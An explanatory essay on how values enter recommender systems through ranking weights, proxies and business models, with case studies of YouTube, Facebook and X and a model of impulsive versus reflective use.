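# Values in Recommender Systems and Accountability for What They Show

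## What is a recommender system, and where do values enter it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will do with them. The items can be posts, videos, songs, products, news stories or job adverts. Recommender systems produce most social media feeds, including TikTok's main feed, as well as the Netflix home page and Amazon's product suggestions. They mostly work without a typed query, so the companies that run them have much more freedom to decide what to show than search engine companies do.

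Recommender systems are older than the web. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked readers questions, sorted them into types and suggested books to suit each type. Staff had to describe every book by hand. GroupLens, which Paul Resnick and others presented in 1994, needed no such descriptions. It used collaborative filtering, which compares users' ratings and recommends to each person what people with similar ratings liked. Amazon launched the first widely known large system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), while most social networks did not adopt recommender systems until the 2010s. By 2018 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, attributed more than 70% of viewing time on the site to recommendations.

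*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The values in a recommender system are those of the people who design, pay for and regulate it, and they enter it as numbers, lists and default settings. Following one feed from the catalogue to the screen shows where this happens.

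### From catalogue to screen

A large platform holds far more items than it could score each time somebody opens the app, so the software first gathers candidates, typically a few hundred. This step can be fast and rough because it only has to pick plausible items, not rank them. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published a description of its own system (X, 2026), which draws candidates from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole network. For the search, a model turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. A post that is not selected at this stage cannot appear, however well it would have scored later.

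X then filters the candidates, removing duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, posts containing words the user has muted, and posts past a certain age.

Next, a model estimates the chance that this user will take each of several actions on each remaining candidate. X's model covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, pausing to read, blocking the author and reporting the post. The estimates rest mainly on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. Platforms have a lot of this behaviour to learn from. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any single post and are accurate only over millions of posts and people. On most platforms users engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended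 to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

The software now has a set of probabilities for each post and needs one number to sort by. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Suppose there are two posts and two actions.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 13 likes |
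|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.43 |

With both weights at 1, A wins. With a reply worth 13 likes, B wins easily. The predictions are the same in both columns, and only the designer's judgement about the worth of a reply has changed. The order flips when the reply weight passes 3, and no improvement in the model's accuracy would tell anyone which side of 3 to choose. (The 13 is not outlandish. In the weights that X released in August 2026 a predicted reply counted for ten predicted likes, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report.)

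A company could choose the weight by experiment, testing several and keeping the one that brings the most users back the next day. This is sensible, but it still depends on a judgement, because someone has to decide to use return visits as the test.

Weights can also be negative. Suppose the system estimates a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report B and no chance that they will report A, and the designer sets the weight of a report at −300. B's score falls by 0.30 to 0.13, which puts it below A again. The weight is this large because it multiplies the estimated chance that one viewer will report B, not the number of reports B has received. Reports are rare, so a small weight would hardly change the score.

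If the software sorted only by score, a user who likes one author's posts might get a whole screen of them. Designers therefore add rules that re-rank the list. Antipov found rules in X's August code that reduce the scores of an author's second and later posts, multiply by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and move similar posts apart. Another rule lifts some new posts by little-known authors towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place. After selection, a final filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

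X's staff chose those adjustments rather than deriving them from the predictions. They gave up some expected engagement because they thought variety and a chance for newcomers were worth it. X's statement of May 2026 that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" is about what goes into the predictive model. The same document lists the damping of repeated authors and the adjustment for accounts outside the user's network, both of which are rules that people wrote.

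A change in any of these numbers affects several groups at once. When the reply weight goes from 1 to 13, users see more posts that start conversations or arguments. The creator of B gains some of the audience that the creator of A loses. Advertisers' adverts appear next to different material, and the platform's owners gain or lose revenue from the extra replies. The change also affects the public, including people who never open the app but live among those who do. Stray and colleagues point out that these interests conflict, and that a feed which is good for each individual may still be bad for society. They also note that a recommender can discriminate by showing a job advert mostly to one group. People outside that group may never learn that the job existed.

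### Choices that look technical

Values are easiest to see in a recommender system's weights, because people set those numbers by hand. In *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, a case study of YouTube, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2020) look for values in much less obvious places. They include economic models, legal requirements and engineering habits among the things that shape what counts as a good recommendation.

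Collaborative filtering assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again, so it needs records of behaviour and can ignore what a video contains. This is very convenient for an engineer with millions of unlabelled videos. But it also treats what people did as what they want, and it gives the software no information about whether a video is true or fit for a child. This is at least part of why platforms built this way have had such trouble with misinformation and extremism.

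Values can enter a recommender system through the labels attached to content. An American law on children's privacy led YouTube to introduce a "made for kids" label, and videos with that label are more likely to appear beside other videos made for kids. In 2019 the company said it was limiting recommendations of "borderline" videos, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. Somebody has to decide which videos count as borderline, but the ranking code receives that decision as just another number attached to a video, with no sign that it began as a judgement.

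Values also enter through the interface. In the early 2020s, YouTube users could not make the subscriptions page their default instead of the recommendations page, and they could object to a recommendation only by pressing "not interested" on a single video. Layout also affects the data, because people pay more attention to items near the top of a list, so a click on the first item is partly a response to its position. Engineers try to estimate and subtract this effect, but when they underestimate it, some of the influence of earlier rankings is counted as evidence of users' tastes.

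Finally, a team has to measure whether its system works. A standard handbook that Rieder and colleagues examined lists fourteen criteria, among them accuracy, novelty, serendipity, diversity, privacy and the ability to run at scale. A team can't maximise all fourteen, and it tends to neglect the ones it doesn't measure. YouTube may be an example. In a 2010 paper about the system, its engineers wrote that users should understand why a video was recommended, and they mentioned diversity and privacy. Their 2016 paper omits those aims but keeps a preference for recent uploads. The change shows which problems the engineers thought worth writing up, though it doesn't prove that YouTube dropped the other aims from its product.

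Designers' intentions only partly explain what a recommender system shows. Rieder and colleagues call recommendations "a distributed accomplishment", because they also depend on what vast numbers of people upload, watch and skip. If a system recommends extreme political videos, the cause could be the owners' politics, their indifference, or an audience that keeps clicking, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Similarly, people dispute whether Twitter's users are too negative or its ranking rewards negativity, and the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that each feeds the other.

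### Why a time-ordered feed is not neutral

A platform that stopped ranking posts and showed those from followed accounts, newest first, would still face this problem, but time order has merits. It does not depend on what a post says or who is reading, it needs no profiling, and any user can check that the platform is keeping to it.

But showing the newest posts first still favours some people over others, because hardly anyone reads to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. If a user follows ten accounts, and one posts eleven times a day while the other nine post once each, all at random hours, the feed gets twenty posts a day. A user who opens the app once and reads the newest six will see an average of 3.3 posts from the busy account, and is almost certain (99.8%) to see at least one. Each of the other nine accounts has a 30% chance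 of appearing. An account holder who works this out will post more often, and just before the audience wakes up or leaves work.

Ordering a feed by time treats every post alike, in a sense, but it treats authors differently when some post more than others. In the example, one account in ten supplies 55% of the feed. The user chose to follow that account and can unfollow it, but following an account indicates little about how much of it the user wants to see. Giving each author one place would treat authors alike but leave out ten of the busy account's eleven posts. No rule can treat both posts and authors alike unless everyone posts equally often. Shuffling the feed at random would still leave the busy account with eleven of the twenty posts.

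So a platform has to favour something. This also matters for research, because the time-ordered feed is a common baseline for measuring amplification, the extra exposure that ranking gives an item. The baseline is convenient, but it also favours some items over others.

### Curation, content moderation and accountability

Curation means all the choices that decide what people see and how prominently, including ranking. In content moderation, which is narrower, a person or a classifier decides whether an item breaks a platform's rules, and the platform removes, labels or restricts items that do. Most posts never come up for such a decision, but every post in a feed has a position. A moderation decision concerns one item, and its author can in principle discover and dispute it, whereas a post's position differs for every viewer and can change at the next refresh.

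Platforms also combine moderation and curation. Facebook issued guidelines in 2020 on content that it allows but may decline to recommend. On X, certain labels keep a post out of recommendations to people who don't follow its author, while followers can still see it. In such cases, the judgment about the post is part of moderation, and the resulting loss of reach is part of curation. In a simplified simulation that the Knight First Amendment Institute ran, cutting the chance that users see a post by 10% made almost no difference to how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on the simulated network, but they illustrate how suddenly reach can drop. Authors can seldom tell when a platform has limited a post's reach, because reach varies widely from post to post anyway.

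Accountability for such choices has four parts: an actor whose conduct is at issue, a forum to which the actor answers, a duty on the actor to explain and justify what it did, and consequences that the forum can impose. For the reply weight of 13, the actor is the company, even if one engineer typed the number and one manager approved it. The forum might be a regulator, a court or a board of directors. An adequate explanation would cover why the company chose 13 over 2, what it expected to happen and what its tests found. The consequences might be a fine or an order to change the weight.

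Accountability is weaker when one of its parts is missing. Pensler (2026) reports in *Auf GitHub* that when X released its ranking and filtering code in August 2026, its product vice-president, Keith Coleman, said the aim was to let people audit and criticise it and that X would listen. The release provided a useful explanation, but it gave critics no power to make X change any weights.

A company called to account for a feed may answer that its users' clicks produced it. This is partly right, because recommendations are a joint product of the company and its users, but the company alone set the weights.

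## How do designers decide what a feed should maximise?

A company sets its weights to serve some goal, which usually begins as a phrase such as "satisfied users". Software can only maximise something it can count, so a team picks a measurable stand-in for the goal, which engineers call a proxy. The team then adjusts the ranking until the proxy goes up and hopes that satisfaction has gone up too.

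Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, have described the usual steps from their own experience. Their account starts after somebody has decided which value to pursue. They give no procedure for making that decision and list it among the field's major open problems. Senior executives made the decision at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

### From a goal to a number

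A product team of managers, engineers and data scientists usually chooses the proxy that a feed maximises. They have several candidate proxies for user satisfaction, all flawed. Clicks are plentiful, but people click before they have seen the content. Time spent is a better proxy, but Stray and colleagues point out that if older users read more slowly, it will make them look more satisfied than they are. Return visits might only reflect habit. The team can ask users directly in a survey, but few answer. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders", which doesn't specify whose value a given click represents.

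Some values, such as diversity in news, are not obvious from users' behaviour. In one worked example, a team measures diversity by asking human raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, then training a model to predict the raters' answers for any list of articles. Whoever writes the question therefore decides what counts as diversity on that platform.

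Engineers then build the measure into the ranking, often as one more term in the weighted sum, and try different weights. They test first on records of past behaviour, which takes little effort, and then on live users in an A/B test. Software splits some users into two groups, gives one the current ranking and the other the new one, and compares the results. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too big to be explained by chance must come from the ranking.

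These tests are much better at measuring behaviour than opinion. Suppose each group has a million users, and 60.0% of the first group return the following week, against 60.2% of the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.14 percentage points, so the team can be fairly confident that the new ranking brought people back. Now suppose one user in a thousand answers a satisfaction survey, and about 70% of those who answer say they are satisfied. With only a thousand answers per group, chance can easily produce a gap of three or four points. The team would need about 400,000 answers per group to detect a 0.2-point improvement. This is at least part of why companies rely on behaviour even when they know it is a poor guide to satisfaction.

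Results are often mixed. For example, diversity might rise while time spent falls. According to Stray and colleagues, people inside the company then negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Engagement carries a lot of weight in that negotiation because advertising revenue depends on it. If the change goes ahead, the team may also set a guardrail, which limits how much other teams' later changes may lower the new measure. The guardrail is also a value judgement, and it can stay in place after the people who set it have left.

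A proxy also tends to get worse with use. Once people know that a number decides something important, they try to improve the number itself, as teachers do when they teach to the test. Economists call this Goodhart's law. An A/B test is unlikely to catch it because both groups of users see posts from the same authors. Those authors have no reason to change what they make while only a small fraction of their audience has the new ranking, so they change it after the launch.

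### YouTube: clicks, watch time, surveys

YouTube's early recommender favoured videos that people clicked, and uploaders learned to win clicks with misleading titles and preview images. In September 2011 the engineer Cristos Goodrow emailed the company's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) reprints Goodrow's argument. In his example, somebody searches for how to tie a bow tie, and YouTube can recommend a one-minute explanation or a ten-minute one full of jokes. Goodrow wanted to recommend the longer video, and expected colleagues at Google Search to disagree. Their disagreement was about what YouTube was for, so no experiment could have settled it.

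YouTube switched from maximising views to maximising watch time in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, Goodrow recalled on the company's blog in 2021. If the team had still measured success by views, it would have considered this a disaster and reversed the change. Instead, the leadership set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which YouTube reached in October 2016.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people watch things they later wish they hadn't. YouTube therefore began asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time", and somebody had to decide to exclude those with three. Since hardly anyone fills in a survey, engineers trained a model on the answers they had to predict everyone else's. They keep some real answers out of the training to check the predictions. Most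 of the satisfaction that the system maximises is therefore an estimate, which can be no better than the sample of people willing to answer.

The surveys supplemented the older signals. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google described a YouTube ranker that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers manually tuned the weights that combined the two. YouTube now tells creators that it aims for viewers' long-term satisfaction, but it doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted five-star rating counts relative to another ten minutes of viewing.

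### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the teams building its feed would change their main goal from finding relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Staff also hoped the change would revive comments and original posts, which had been declining through 2017, according to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported on them in September 2021.

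The team used points to measure how "meaningful" an interaction was. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. Under this scheme, four long comments (120 points) outscored a hundred likes, whether the commenters were congratulating the author on a new baby or accusing each other of lying. The scheme treated effort as a sign of meaning, although people also put a lot of effort into angry comments.

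Facebook's data scientists warned that the change had unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshares. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they published. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. An A/B test before the launch could not have detected this shift, because the party changed its posts only after the ranking had changed for everybody.

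As a remedy, staff proposed removing the extra credit that the ranking gave to posts likely to set off long chains of reshares, and in 2020 Facebook did so for posts on civic and health topics. When a manager, Anna Stepanov, asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was reluctant. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," Stepanov wrote afterwards. MSI was the company's abbreviation for the new metric, which it had introduced to improve the feed.

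The anger reaction is the clearest case of staff correcting a weight. From 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, while love and sadness counted as two likes each, as the *Washington Post* reported in October 2021. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their overall activity did not fall. The feared trade-off therefore didn't exist for this weight, but Facebook took about three years to find that out. Zuckerberg's hesitation over reshares suggests that other changes did involve a trade-off, so it would be rash to generalise from this one.

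Facebook's feed has since moved away from friends' posts. In November 2025, a US federal judge in an antitrust case found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends. They spend much of the rest on videos that the recommender picks from accounts they don't follow. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes lists of the signals and predictions that its feeds use, but not the current point values, and the public knows the 2018 values only because of a leak.

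### Twitter and X: published weights

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of its recommendation code, including the formula that turned predictions into a score. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, no major social media platform had published its formula before. But the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics found that the data, key parameters, lists of inputs and trained models were missing or abstracted. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a site where programmers share code).

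PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting software, reproduces the weights from Twitter's notes of April 2023. Twitter gave the largest positive weight, 75, to a reply that the post's author then responded to. The table compares some of the other weights with those Antipov found in the code of August 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight, April 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
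| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with other negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like in 2023 and ten times in 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an English-language explanation of X's code, notes that the weights are partly a correction for how common each action is, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that X now cares less about conversation. For example, a report counts against a post with 468 times the weight of a like, but X estimates that a viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so reports on average take away less than half of what likes add. Separating the value judgement in a weight from the correction for rarity requires knowing how often people take each action, and X hasn't published full figures for that.

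X now makes these predictions with a ranker adapted from Grok-1, a language model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it released the ranker's code in January 2026. Earlier rankers relied partly on inputs that engineers had designed by hand, while the new one learns from the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to and shared. PPC Land reported that Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, promised new code every four weeks with notes on what had changed. According to Dataconomy, Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates social platforms in an EU-funded project, said that X had supplied the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Another researcher, Foroughifar, pointed out that biased training data could bias the model whatever the code looked like.

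X has since filled some of these gaps. In May it added a small trained model that anyone can run, though X's notes still gave the formula without the numbers. The August release included the working weights and the code that trains the ranker, with synthetic data in place of users' records.

The newest release dates from early December 2026. Mick, an X user rather than a researcher, goes through it with the help of an AI model in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, but the figures are specific. The weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and now −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10% and the last is 5%, which suggests that people chose round percentages rather than calculating an optimum.

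Relative to likes, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" has become lighter since August, although Mick correctly describes the latest step as an increase on the week before. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, a proportionally larger increase than the penalty's, so a predicted "not interested" now cancels 79 predicted likes, down from 86 in August. Anyone who follows a single weight from release to release could get the direction of a change wrong.

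The December code also shows X dealing with Goodhart's law. Replies earn points, so people write posts designed to attract them. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click, and according to its notes, predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count. Software based on Grok applies the labels, so X has had to define the difference between a reply that somebody wanted to write and one that the post's author tried to elicit. Mick could not confirm that the penalty is in force, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code.

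The published code also omits the results of the A/B tests that led X to prefer 55.72 to 53.07. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four, but the effect on their reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explained, and only Twitter could have measured it. Rieder and colleagues argue that even complete code and trained models would not explain why designers made their decisions. The live system may also differ from the published one. Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

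### When the owner gives the order

An owner can skip all of these steps. The best-known case began on 12 February 2023, when Musk's tweet about the Super Bowl got about 9 million views and President Biden's got 29 million. The newsletter *Platformer*, citing employees and internal messages, reported that Musk had about 80 engineers work through the night and that they multiplied the scores of his tweets by 1,000. The next day, many users found their feeds full of his tweets. Musk called the report bogus and said the figures for views and likes showed no unusual boost.

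The code that Twitter published six weeks later included labels recording whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said the labels were used only for statistics, and quickly removed them. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann says the earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. That seems a bit strong if the engineers were telling the truth, since counting views of Musk's posts does not increase them. But a company that tracks one person's reach whenever it tests a change has in effect made that reach one of its metrics.

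Musk has also publicly directed what X's feed should maximise. In January 2025 he wrote that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the total time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent. He said the algorithm would change, with the goal of maximising "unregretted user-seconds". X has not published a way of measuring regret. The December 2026 weights cover signals such as likes, replies and time spent on a post, any of which might or might not track regret.

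In most of the documented cases at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg approved plans that staff had drawn up. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that policy executives had worried that a change to political news in late 2017 would hit right-wing sites hardest. Engineers reworked it so that left-leaning sites such as *Mother Jones* lost more than they would have under the original plan, and Zuckerberg approved the result. Facebook denied that it had meant to affect particular publishers. After the US election of November 2020, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to temporarily give more weight to an internal score of news publishers' quality, according to the *New York Times*. Many people who dislike the first decision would welcome the second, but both depended on the approval of Zuckerberg, who could not be outvoted because he controls the company's votes.

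### What designers and their tests miss

Users provide data but have almost no say in what a feed maximises. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 10 people who build recommender systems and 20 people who use them. The interviews covered Chinese platforms that sell local services, such as restaurant meals and travel, where most customers choose from the recommended list rather than searching. The largest such platform, Meituan, had 510 million paying users in 2020.

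The interviews covered five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. Builders and users both considered these values important but often understood them differently. They had different ideas of fairness, for example. (Researchers use the word both for treating users alike and for giving items a fair share of exposure, and a system can do one without the other.) Builders described the measures they had taken on privacy and trustworthiness, but users thought them insufficient. Chen and colleagues attribute the tensions partly to different objectives and expectations and partly to power, since only the builders can change the system. Thirty interviews about one kind of platform in one country can't establish how common these views are. But an A/B test would miss this kind of disagreement entirely, because it counts a user who distrusts a platform and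 still orders dinner on it as a success.

Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that academic research has mostly failed to supply better measures. Their title comes from a 2011 complaint by Xavier Amatriain that researchers treated star ratings as if the step from two stars to three were the same size as the step from four to five. The field has largely moved on from predicting stars, but Said and colleagues think its habits have survived. Even among papers specifically about evaluation, 32% use a single metric, over 70% use three or fewer, and nearly half use a single dataset. Different software packages give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, and most studies report only one run, although the random numbers used to start it can change the outcome. In some cases these differences are larger than the improvement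 a paper reports.

Companies can test on live users, so not all of this applies to them. But they also use records of past behaviour to decide which ideas to test live, and those records share the fault that Said and colleagues consider most basic. To test a new system on such records, a researcher hides some of the items a user chose in the past and checks whether the system predicts them. But the user chose from what an older recommender had offered. If the new system suggests a video that the user never came across and would have liked much more, the suggestion counts as a mistake.

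## How does making money change what gets recommended?

How closely engagement tracks revenue depends on whether a company sells users' attention to advertisers, sells monthly subscriptions, or takes a share of what people buy.

### From revenue to ranking

A service funded by advertising earns roughly

revenue = visits × items per visit × adverts per item × price per advert

Advertisers pay each time an advert is shown or clicked. A ranking that keeps people scrolling immediately increases the number of adverts they see, so predicted watch time can end up with a large weight in the ranking even if nobody on the team mentions money.

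For much of a visit, the company and the user want the same thing. A person who finds nothing worth reading closes the app and sees no more adverts, and most advertisers don't want to appear beside gore. The company's and user's interests diverge later in the visit, because the company earns as much from ten minutes the user regrets as from ten minutes they enjoy. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time left more room for adverts. *Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether watch time is a better guide to satisfaction than clicks, or whether it favours videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards.

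A subscription service earns a fee for each month a subscriber stays. At $10 a month, if 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays $200. If 4% cancel, the average subscriber stays 25 months and pays $250. Extra hours of viewing within a month earn nothing more, so the company has less reason to prolong each viewing session. But people who stop watching tend to cancel, and the company can count viewing hours the next day, while cancellations take months to show up. Subscription services therefore also use viewing time as a proxy for whether people will stay.

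*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models how better predictions raise viewing. A crude recommender defaults to the most popular title. A better one identifies people who would prefer something else and recommends that, so some of them watch it instead of watching nothing. In the model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal, and the extra viewers are people who would have preferred to watch nothing without that bonus. The extra viewing appears to benefit Netflix. Viewers also benefit if the bonus represents saved searching, but they may not if it represents the pull of whatever is at the top of the screen.

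A marketplace takes a commission on each sale, and sellers can also pay for prominent placement. Suppose the commission is 15% and the marketplace is ranking three kettles. The seller of kettle C pays $2 per click, and 15% of shoppers click.

| | Price | Chance of a sale | Expected commission | Expected advertising fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | $20 | 10% | $0.30 | none | $0.30 |
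| Kettle B | $40 | 6% | $0.36 | none | $0.36 |
| Kettle C | $20 | 4% | $0.12 | $0.30 | $0.42 |

Ranking by revenue gives C, B, A, the reverse of the order in which shoppers would buy them. A marketplace that always ranked this way would lose customers, and some rankings help both the marketplace and its shoppers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, although the gains were uneven.

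Few large companies fit a single model. Netflix and Spotify sell adverts as well as subscriptions, and Amazon has all three kinds of income. (Public broadcasters, which mostly need none of them, build recommenders too.)

### The scrolling self and the reflective self

Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could build a feed they regret using. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it without knowing whether the guest wanted more or hoped somebody would take the bowl away.

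Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self weighs an item against what else the user could do with the time, and they treat this self's judgement as what the user really wants.

Suppose a user of Feed X continues after each item with probability 0.9, so an average session lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items. Each item is worth 1 to the user but takes time worth 1.2, so the session is a net loss of 2. On Feed Y, the user continues with probability 0.75, so an average session lasts 4 items. Each is worth 2 and takes the same amount of time, for a net gain of 3.2. A company that compares the feeds by engagement will pick X, although the user would prefer Y.

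A user who foresaw this would never open X, because in the paper the reflective self decides whether to visit and stays away if it expects a loss. Users would therefore open X only if they misjudged it or if the time they spent on each item were worth slightly less to them. If that time were worth 0.95 per item, X would yield a net gain of 0.5 and Y a net gain of 4.2. A user who foresaw these results would open either feed, and a platform maximizing engagement would still choose X, the worse one.

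The full model splits a session into two phases. At first the reflective self is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each of these items is worth v on average and costs W, the value of the same time spent elsewhere. Once it has had enough, the items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self still carries on with probability p each time. This gives

average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

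average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, the results for different values of p are as follows.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

As the feed gets more gripping, users spend longer in each session but benefit less, until engagement peaks at the point where they gain nothing. If the feed gets slightly more gripping than that, they quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company's engagement metrics would have improved steadily until then.

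Sessions also get longer when a company raises q, because the reflective self stays interested for longer, and in that case the user benefits. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of the two it has done. Some material is both more gripping and more worthwhile, so engagement can be a good guide to user benefit up to a point and a bad one beyond it.

The model excludes profit by design, but adding it is easy. If a feed shows one advert per five items and advertisers pay $10 per thousand impressions, an average session earns 2 cents on X and 0.8 cents on Y. Even a company that knew users preferred Y would lose money by switching to it, unless Y brought people back two and a half times as often.

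### How badly does behaviour mislead?

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some American smartphone users to cut back and gave others a tool for limiting their own use. They estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That is a large share, but people apparently don't want to give up the rest.

Recommenders may learn more from people's impulsive behaviour than from their considered choices. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more alike across people. A system that learns from behaviour therefore gets good at provoking these reactions, which then become its next training data. Lerman offers no new experiment, and extends the argument to polarisation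 and teenagers' mental health, where the causal evidence is disputed. The narrower claim, that easily predicted behaviour gets too much weight, seems more secure.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a recommender cannot infer from behaviour what people want to want. Somebody may click on every story about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now and wish they didn't, so a recommender would almost certainly have to ask about that wish in order to serve it. The claim seems a bit too strong, because muting a word or setting a time limit is also behaviour, and it is some evidence of what a person would rather want. But people do these things far less often than they click, so these signals have little effect on recommendations unless a designer deliberately gives them a large weight.

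### Targets for time spent

YouTube's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day is public because the people who set it were proud of it. Evidence of other companies' targets has come out in court. Reuters reported that at the Los Angeles trial that ended in a 2026 verdict against Meta, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase the time users spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time. At the trial, he testified that the company used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

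In October 2024, Kentucky sued TikTok but failed to redact parts of its complaint properly, so Kentucky Public Radio and NPR could report on the company documents it quoted. The documents described a tool that prompts teenagers to stop using the app after an hour. In TikTok's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and the company planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

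The documents establish that targets for time spent existed. They also show that a company tested a feature it presented as a limit on use, found that it hardly limited use, and did not treat that as a failure. But lawyers suing a company select its most damaging sentences, and a target for time spent doesn't show how engineers set any particular weight.

### Does keeping users require satisfying them?

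Companies reply that they look further ahead than the next click. When Zuckerberg announced Facebook's new goal in January 2018, he wrote that doing the right thing would be "good for our community and our business over the long term too". On this view, people leave a service they regret using, so a company that maximises retention over several years will also maximise satisfaction.

Some evidence from inside the companies supports this. Google researchers reported in 2015 that people who saw too many poor adverts learned to ignore adverts in general. The company halved the number it showed on mobile searches, and the researchers estimated that this would raise revenue in the long run. In 2022, Facebook's analysts reported that when they sent some users far fewer notifications, those users visited less at first, but their visits more than recovered over about a year.

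*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which behaviours precede lasting use of a service. About 4% of the people it studied, all of whom had barely been using the service, became regular users. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied material both predicted this change. Several shallower signals were also correlated with it, but the direction of those correlations reversed once the researchers adjusted for how many items people had seen. So a company that optimises for retention would not simply be chasing clicks, although a correlation can't show that getting people to save more would bring them back.

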